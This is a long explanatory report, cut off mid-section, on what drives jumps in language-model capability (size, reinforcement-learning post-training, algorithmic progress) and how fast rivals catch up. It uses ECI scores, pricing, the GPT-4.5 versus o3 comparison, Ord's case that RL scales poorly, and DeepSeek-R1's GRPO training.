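# Model size, post-training and algorithmic progress as causes of jumps in AI capability, and how quickly rivals catch up

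## What a capability jump is and what can cause it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new large language models every few weeks or months, and most are a little better than the ones before. Occasionally a new model is much better than the record of earlier models would suggest. This is called a capability jump, and researchers disagree about what causes it. The developer may have trained a larger model, given it far more practice on tasks with scored results, or found methods and data that get more out of the same computation. The cause affects how much the new ability costs to use and how long competitors need to match it.

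### How a language model is made

A model processes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The model consists of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers arranged in large grids. To produce a token, the program turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by these grids and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

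The parameters begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token at every position in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the true tokens more probable. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts the text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08.

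A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and they also use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, such as solving a maths problem with a known solution or writing a program that must pass tests. A grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Large-scale RL produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

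Older designs use every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. "A larger model" can refer to either number, and the cost of running a model depends mostly on the active one.

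### What training and answering cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. The program multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

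DeepSeek published both numbers for its model, and the research group Epoch AI uses the same formula to calculate 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI infers another 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for post-training from the chip hours DeepSeek reported. Most leading companies disclose much less. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that the RL stage used between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining.

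A finished model needs only the forward pass, so each token it writes takes about 2 operations per active parameter. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, that is 2 × 10^11 operations. An answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 operations, and the same answer after 9,500 tokens of reasoning takes twenty times as many. A user pays the price per token times the number of tokens, and some possible causes of a jump change the price while others change the number of tokens. The operation count is approximate because it leaves out the extra computation for long texts and the memory needed to hold all the parameters, active or not. A mixture-of-experts model therefore costs more to serve than its active parameter count implies.

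### Scaling laws

A large training run costs a fortune, and a laboratory would like to know beforehand what it will buy. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to many smaller runs in order to predict the loss of a bigger one. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and arrived at this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

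L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the additional loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues found α to be about 0.34, which means that doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the parameter term. The next doubling adds twice as many parameters and removes about a fifth of what is left.

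Because the two terms add up, a laboratory can waste compute by shrinking one and neglecting the other. DeepMind had done exactly this with Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters that saw 300 billion tokens. For its successor Chinchilla it spent nearly the same compute (5.9 × 10^23 FLOP against 5.0 × 10^23) on 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the parameter term goes up from 0.05 to 0.08 while the data term drops from 0.25 to 0.16. The model with a quarter of the parameters ends up with the lower loss. (Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI showed in 2024 that the published constants fit the original data poorly, so the decimals illustrate the mechanism and no more.)

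The equation has no term for post-training. It also doesn't show how loss translates into the ability to do a job, and a drop in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 looks trivial to anyone outside the field.

### Algorithmic progress as a multiplier

Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came almost entirely from a better recipe. Algorithmic progress is the general term for such gains: improvements in methods or data that reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 guide for the newsletter of Epoch AI, writes it as a multiplier:

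effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new training recipe reaches the old result with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is threefold, and a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would have before. The laboratory can use the gain to train an equally capable model for less money or a better model for the same money. Most published estimates put efficiency gains at several-fold a year, with very large uncertainty.

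The efficiency multiplier from a method can differ between laboratories. On a plot of capability against training compute, an ordinary improvement moves the whole line sideways by a fixed factor. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the factor grows with the size of the training run. A laboratory can then get a larger efficiency gain from a method the whole field has known for years just by buying more chips for a larger run.

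Ho also considers "algorithmic" something of a misnomer, since better data probably accounts for most of the gain. Developers filter their training text more carefully, generate some of it with other models, and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT in 2019, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore helps followers far more than a leader, which has no stronger model to learn from unless it has trained one and not released it. This is why it helps to have a separate term, catch-up progress, for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has.

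### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Measuring a jump in capability requires a scale. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, work poorly as scales over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right and developers move on to harder tests. Two models released a few years apart may therefore have no test in common.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining the tests together. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave every model one number, its capability, and every benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. The three combine as follows:

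expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a far weaker one close to zero and a far stronger one close to 100%. A computer then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the scores at once. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, the fit can compare A with C through B. The fit doesn't use dates or training compute.

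The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated version. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. On WeirdML, which has the shallower slope, a model's expected score rises from 39% at an ECI of 140 to 59% at 150. On ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, it rises from 25% to 72% over the same range. So a given gain in ECI does not correspond to a fixed gain in percentage points on a test.

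The index's units are also arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon, which the independent evaluator METR measures, is the length of the tasks a model completes half of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. By that conversion, the 20 points between the two models should mean four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. METR measured time horizons of 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 137 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of about seven, so the conversion is useful only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

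A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The pattern persists in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026), which puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

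Developers can also tune a model to popular benchmarks, which inflates its score. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the top two on the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

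Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from internal and public benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's evaluations. Points on the two scales are not equivalent.

### A record is not yet a jump

A capability jump is a score well above the trend line for its date. A new high score alone is not a jump, because the best available model is always improving. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

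Two cases show the difference between a record and a jump. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, but this was expected because the score was only half a point above the existing trend line. The full version of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. The trend line for models without reasoning was then at about 134, and the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval was 139. The gap between o1 and the trend line was equal to more than a year of progress at the old rate.

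By November 2026 the newer line had reached 168, with an interval from about 164 to 174, so a model would have needed more than 174 to stand out as clearly as o1 did. (Later scores compare only loosely with these figures, since Epoch AI refits every model whenever new results come in.)

A jump can also be a bend in the trend line. In an earlier analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that two lines joined at a bend fitted the record scores better than a single line. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, and the best estimate for the date of the bend was April 2024. The first reasoning models came out five months later, which counts against them as the cause. But the method forces the two lines to meet, so a sudden step in the autumn would pull the estimated date earlier. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

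### Three accounts and what each predicts

According to the size account, jumps come from larger models that take more compute to train. The price per token should then go up, because a model with 200 billion active parameters needs twice the operations per token of one with 100 billion. If its developer also doubles the training text, the training run takes four times as much compute, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24. Competitors may know exactly what the leader did but lack the compute to copy it. This kind of lead should hold longest against companies short of chips, including the Chinese developers that US export controls cut off from the best ones.

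On the RL account, post-training causes the jump. The model can stay the same size, so the price per token need not change, but answers get longer and each one costs more. Rivals should catch up soon after they learn the method, because RL has used much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the added training for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. But if a laboratory spends as much compute on RL as on pretraining, as xAI suggested it had done for Grok 4, a rival that knows the method but lacks the chips can't catch up quickly. The RL account then implies the same durable lead as the size account.

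If algorithmic progress caused the jump, the leader has found a way to get more capability from each computing operation. A smaller model can now do the work of a larger one, and the price of a given level of capability should fall. The lead lasts until rivals learn the method, which may happen when an employee changes jobs, a competitor publishes the idea or someone else discovers it independently. The lead can last longer if the improvement depends on scale, because a follower who knows the method but trains at a smaller scale gets only part of the benefit.

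Prices are weaker evidence of algorithmic progress than they appear. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models were better than the previous versions, up to 30% faster and cheaper, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. Algorithmic progress would produce a better model at a lower price, but so would newer chips or a decision to accept a thinner margin.

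Leads are easier to observe. A follower's lag is the time it takes to match a score after the leader reaches it. Dividing the capability gap by the frontier's rate of progress also gives an estimate of the lag. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, which puts the tenth model about four months behind the best. A short lag does not prove that followers copied the leader, since several laboratories may already have been working on the same idea.

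### Why the causes are hard to separate

RL and algorithmic progress are hard to separate, partly because RL is a stage of training and inventing a good way to do it is also an improvement in method. Ho's newsletter counts OpenAI's first reasoning models as a clear example of software progress, alongside the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all language models. Epoch AI's research overview, *AI software progress*, lists an analysis that found reasoning models to be as large an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The same release can therefore count as evidence for RL in one study and for algorithmic progress in another. Compute data do little to settle the question because, as Ho concedes, too few developers publish their post-training figures to establish a reliable trend.

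Size and method are just as hard to separate. On an extended version of the ECI, Chinchilla scores 111 and Gopher 104, though their margins of error overlap. Chinchilla had fewer parameters but was trained on more text with the same compute, and it was better because of a discovery about how to divide compute between parameters and training text. A mixture-of-experts design lets a developer multiply the total parameters with little change in compute per token, and the result could reasonably be classed under either size or method. The causes also reinforce each other. A large model can be used to train small, cheaper ones, and RL costs more per attempt on a large model than on a small one, so a better way of running large models makes more RL affordable.

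The dates of the bends fit more than one explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page on the forum LessWrong, that the 2024 bend is in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's line shows no bend that year, but it bends in late 2025 by a similar factor of about two. Many observers attribute the later bend to AI systems that help with the research. nostalgebraist asks why it should not be the same speed-up from RL, reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI. The similar size of the two bends favours that explanation, though the data on a single company's best models are sparse, and two different causes could easily produce indistinguishable slopes.

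Sometimes a developer makes a model smaller but does more post-training. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier. The index is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-4.5 scores about 138.

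## GPT-4.5 and o3: a larger model compared with more reinforcement learning

After GPT-4o, OpenAI tried two ways of making a better model. It put pretrained models of about GPT-4o's quality through large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models o1 and o3. It also pretrained a much larger model, GPT-4.5, and gave it little training in reasoning. These releases come close to being an experiment, though an unplanned one, because the strength of each model before post-training is now public.

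In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The table adds Epoch AI's public ECI scores and OpenAI's launch prices, in dollars per million tokens read and written.

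| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI | Launch price (read / written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 | $5 / $15 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 | $15 / $60 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 | $75 / $150 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 | $10 / $40 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below the two reasoning models, o1 and o3.

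GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than that of GPT-4o's base model, which was a large step by the standards of the time, though it looks small. If the figures follow the usual definition, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 40.5% to 41.6%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not seen. At that rate, GPT-4.5's advantage was worth about fifteen months of pretraining progress. By loss, then, GPT-4.5 was a successful pretraining run, and Weights & Biases, a company that sells machine learning tools, reports that the GPT-4.5 team relied on loss more than on task benchmarks.

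### How OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI has never said which pretrained model each of its products is built on. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside reconstruction, describes most of the company's models as modifications of one another and lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the recent base models. The matching losses suggest that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base or a very similar one. If so, nearly all the differences between the two models come from post-training.

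When OpenAI trains a reasoning model with reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If the answer is correct, training makes the whole attempt, including the chain of thought, more likely. People don't have to write example solutions. Attempts in which the model checks a calculation or abandons a bad approach reach the right answer more often, so training strengthens those habits and the chains of thought get longer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 improved steadily with more RL and with more time to think. The AI Futures Project believes that OpenAI also fine-tuned on high-quality data, so "more RL" here is shorthand for RL combined with that fine-tuning.

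For o3, OpenAI (2025) increased both the training compute and the amount of reasoning per answer by another order of magnitude. It also used RL to teach the model when to search the web, run Python code or manipulate an image. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks.

GPT-4.5 continued the older approach of increasing pretraining compute. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but the philosopher Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative estimates that it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. OpenAI didn't go further because it needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. In the article, Josh You of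 Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a hundredfold increase over GPT-4, to 10^27 FLOP, would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for months.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at GPT-4.5's launch that it was not a reasoning model and would not "crush benchmarks". In its safety assessment, OpenAI rated it below the reasoning models for cybersecurity and autonomy. Josh You believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, which would have been a commercial disaster.

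### The gains in months

On the public ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 18.3 points higher. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, those gains equal about eight months of progress for GPT-4.5 and sixteen for o3. The results are nearly the same on the AECI, where GPT-4.5 gained ten points and o3 gained 22. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a later Anthropic model, cites a pace of about 15.5 AECI points a year, which makes those gains equal to about eight months for GPT-4.5 and seventeen for o3.

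This conversion assumes that a point is worth as much at 130 as at 145. It also uses a pace that partly reflects the gains from o1 and o3, which makes their contribution look smaller. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. At that pace, GPT-4.5's gain was worth about a year and a half of progress and o3's about three years. At either pace, o3's gain was about twice as large as GPT-4.5's.

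GPT-4.5 came out nine and a half months after GPT-4o and improved on it nearly twice as fast as models without reasoning usually improved. It still doesn't qualify as a capability jump. In late February 2025 the trend line for such models was at about 135, and the prediction interval reached about five points above it. GPT-4.5 was less than three points above the line, while o3 was eleven points above it in April.

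### Prices and leads

GPT-4.5 was expensive, as one would expect of a very large model. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Those prices were thirty and fifteen times GPT-4o's, which OpenAI had by then lowered to $2.50 and $10.

The reasoning models' prices are harder to explain. If o1 has the same base as GPT-4o, each token should take about the same number of operations, yet OpenAI charged six times as much per token. Long chains of thought need more memory, but the rest of the difference may have been profit margin. In June 2025 OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and said the cut came from serving the same model more efficiently. That made o3 cheaper per token than GPT-4o.

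Users also pay for the tokens a model uses for reasoning. Ignoring the cost of reading the question, a 500-token answer from GPT-4.5 cost 7.5 cents. An o3 answer of the same length, after 9,500 tokens of reasoning, cost 40 cents at launch and 8 cents after the price cut. A 500-token answer from GPT-4o would have cost half a cent. So o3 was at first more expensive than GPT-4.5 for problems that needed this much reasoning. Two months later, it cost about the same for those problems and far less for ones that needed little reasoning.

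OpenAI announced on 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, that it would remove the model from its API, and it did so in July. On the day of the announcement it released GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Epoch AI scores GPT-4.1 at 137.5, almost the same as GPT-4.5.

Competitors did not need a run of GPT-4.5's size to match its score either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model released three days before GPT-4.5, scored higher. Among models without reasoning, DeepSeek's March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 was within 0.6 points of GPT-4.5 less than four weeks after GPT-4.5's release. GPT-4.5's lead had little value because others could reach the same score with better post-training or a better recipe, whereas the size account predicts a durable lead for the company with the most compute.

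OpenAI's o3 kept its lead longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within about a point of it in seven weeks, and xAI's Grok 4 matched it, within the margin of error, in twelve. No competitor clearly passed it until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, seven months after o3's release. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.

### Reasoning training and computation per answer

OpenAI released a mid-sized base without reasoning training, a similar base with it, and a large base without it, but it never released GPT-4.5's base with o3's training. RL may work better on a stronger base, because a model that already gets some answers right produces more attempts that can be rewarded. If so, GPT-4.5's score understates the benefit of the larger pretraining run.

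Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5. Its ECI is 158.7, 21 points higher than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had fourteen more months to improve its methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to RL. But post-training evidently adds at least as much to a stronger base model as it added to GPT-4o's, since o3 scored 18 points above GPT-4o.

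Differences in computation per answer complicate the comparison more seriously. Epoch AI scores o3 at its high reasoning setting, whereas GPT-4.5 answers more or less directly. Ord has tried to separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers for an early reasoning model. At a fixed answer length, RL notably improved on the base model. The reasoning model could also make good use of chains of thought about thirty times as long, and this contributed considerably more.

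RL still mattered. A model without this training gains much less from thirty times as many tokens, so the training improves results through the long answers. OpenAI also found that o3 did better than o1 at equal cost and response time, which more thinking alone cannot explain. Still, part of o3's gain has to be paid for again with every answer. GPT-4.5's users also paid for its improvement on every answer, through the price per token, so the difference in computation is a weaker objection to the comparison.

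The result is strong evidence that RL and long reasoning together caused OpenAI's jump, but weaker evidence about how much either would have achieved alone.

### The same pattern at Anthropic

Anthropic's models provide a check with different data and a different training team. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, an improved version that many people call Claude 3.6 followed in October, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, all three have a pretraining loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (The loss is not comparable with OpenAI's, since each company uses its own test text and units.)

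The larger gain came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first model that could reason at length. Epoch AI scored it at about 142 with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. Anthropic charged the same $3 and $15 per million tokens for all three models, as the RL account predicts, but an answer could cost much more because the model could use more tokens to think.

The Sonnets gained 10.5 points from first to last, as much as OpenAI got from GPT-4.5's far larger pretraining run. But this took eight months, and ordinary progress of 15.5 points a year would bring just over ten points in that time, so Claude 3.7 was on Anthropic's trend line. The Sonnets' gain confirms that a company can raise capability a good deal without improving pretraining, but it was not a jump.

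### The acceleration of 2024

Two companies' models are a small sample. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the effect of reasoning across the field, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test.

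On the first three measures, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 mainly illustrate the jump, which a single change of method could produce. To sustain the faster improvement for years, developers must keep adding something, whether RL compute, thinking time or better methods.

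Epoch AI is cautious about the cause because heavier RL, more computation per answer and visible chains of thought all arrived within a few months, so the two lines cannot separate their effects. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted some of the measures well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, close to when the first reasoning models appeared.

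WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the tasks developers have concentrated on in RL. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. But the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can grade the answers, so the acceleration may be much smaller in work that is hard to grade.

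### Toby Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In October 2025 Ord argued that the gains from RL were real but would soon become too expensive to repeat. His argument starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, one against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used per answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the logarithmic horizontal axes, but the spacing implies that each covers a factor of about 100.

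A hundred times more compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, a little over half as much. Written as rough equations for the middle of the range, where k is the factor by which compute grows:

gain from longer answers ≈ 30 × log₁₀ k percentage points

gain from more RL ≈ 15 × log₁₀ k percentage points

Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% by RL alone therefore takes 10,000 times the compute, while making answers 100 times longer achieves the same gain. In general, RL compute has to grow by a factor of k² to match the gain from making answers k times longer. Ord checked the slope on a graph from o3's launch, in which accuracy rose from 26% to 88% with about 10,000 times more RL. Results on other tests fit too. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and the improvement was about what o1 would have gained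 from using three times as many tokens.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses published estimates that 100 times more pretraining improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more computation per answer. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining than the one before. By the k² rule, matching the gain from another such step would take a million (1,000²) times more RL.

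Scaling up RL had nonetheless been cheap, because companies started with so little of it. Suppose RL first adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. Ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining cost. Another tenfold increase makes RL cost as much as pretraining, bringing the total to 2. The next raises the total to 11, which is 5.5 times as much, and after that every tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by nearly ten. Ord took xAI's presentation of Grok 4 as a sign that the company's RL already cost as much as its pretraining. On this view, there might be one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. Pretraining had stalled as well, so companies would have to rely on longer answers, which raise the cost of every use.

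A companion essay by Ord, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), offers a reason for the shallow slope. Late in pretraining, each token of text still gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In RL on a task that it can only pass or fail, a model that succeeds with probability p learns at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per attempt.

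This is at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a long software task of a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions. Ord expects RL to produce deep ability in the skills that developers train, but less of the general improvement that came automatically with pretraining. The WeirdML result fits this prediction.

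The essay concedes that a grader can give partial credit, and that a bit of information about whether a program works may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a web comment. Other commentators replied that RL can matter without raising general ability. They argued that if it teaches enough separate skills, including how to prepare training tasks for new jobs, a developer can extend a model to whatever work it wants. They also expected total spending on compute to slow before anyone exhausted pretraining. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining was not finished and would return once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

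Ord's derivation is also limited because its slopes come from one company's graphs, largely for one contest, and describe a fixed training recipe. Better tasks, graders or learning procedures would shift the whole curve, and a company could then make progress without the million-fold increase. His figures show what progress would require if companies only scaled up the existing recipe, so they can't be used to predict how quickly researchers will find a better one.

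The comparison of o1 with o3 does support the claim of diminishing returns. The first round of reasoning training, from GPT-4o to o1, added 15.5 AECI points. From o1 to o3, ten times more training compute and ten times more reasoning added another 6.5. Grok 4, despite its extensive RL, scored no higher than o3 had three months earlier.

### Progress since the forecast

Ord expected additional training compute to bring less progress, but progress at the frontier has not slowed. The best ECI score rose from 150.3 in October 2025, when the argument appeared, to 162.5 the following June. This gain of 12 points in eight months is slightly above the usual pace.

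Ord took for granted that pretraining had stalled, but the stall may have ended four months after the forecast. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham place the turning point in February 2026 and estimate that the loss has since fallen about seven times as fast as before. Ord suspects that the change is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. If the change is real, most progress since then cannot be used to test what RL achieves by itself, because pretraining was improving too.

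The period from o3 to GPT-5.2 is a better test, because OpenAI's base models hardly changed. Over those eight months the standard versions gained 6.3 ECI points, or between 9 and 10 a year. The Pro versions, which use more computation on each answer, gained 7.6 points in six months, or about 15 a year. This is what Ord would expect if longer answers accounted for more of the gains and RL for less. But each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the slower rate may be noise.

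## DeepSeek-R1: how a gain from reinforcement learning was copied

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said that reinforcement learning (RL) had taught the model to reason, but it kept the details of the training secret and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download its parameters and read a paper on how the company had trained it.

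In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the lag at 130 days, counting from the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to the day R1's parameters became public. Raschka compares the models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

In mathematics, DeepSeek was even closer. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, against 79.2% for a version of the full o1 dated 17 December, five weeks before R1. DeepSeek had matched o1's reasoning but was further behind on tests that depend on knowledge. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 47.0%. R1 cost $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written, less than 4% of o1's launch prices.

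### Reinforcement learning on an existing base model

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind DeepSeek-V3, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first applied RL directly to this model, with no example solutions to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. The template did not otherwise constrain how the model reasoned.

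In each training step the model attempts 32 questions, 16 times each. A program checks the attempts automatically and gives each correct one 1 and each wrong one 0. (There is also a reward for using the markers properly, which the example below leaves out.)

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

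Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a larger effect than a common success on an easy one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

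To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much any single update can gain from changing an attempt's probability. It also applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy, which the researchers replaced every 400 steps.

PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation and makes training easier to set up. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a maths test with a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so DeepSeek could probably have got a similar result without GRPO.

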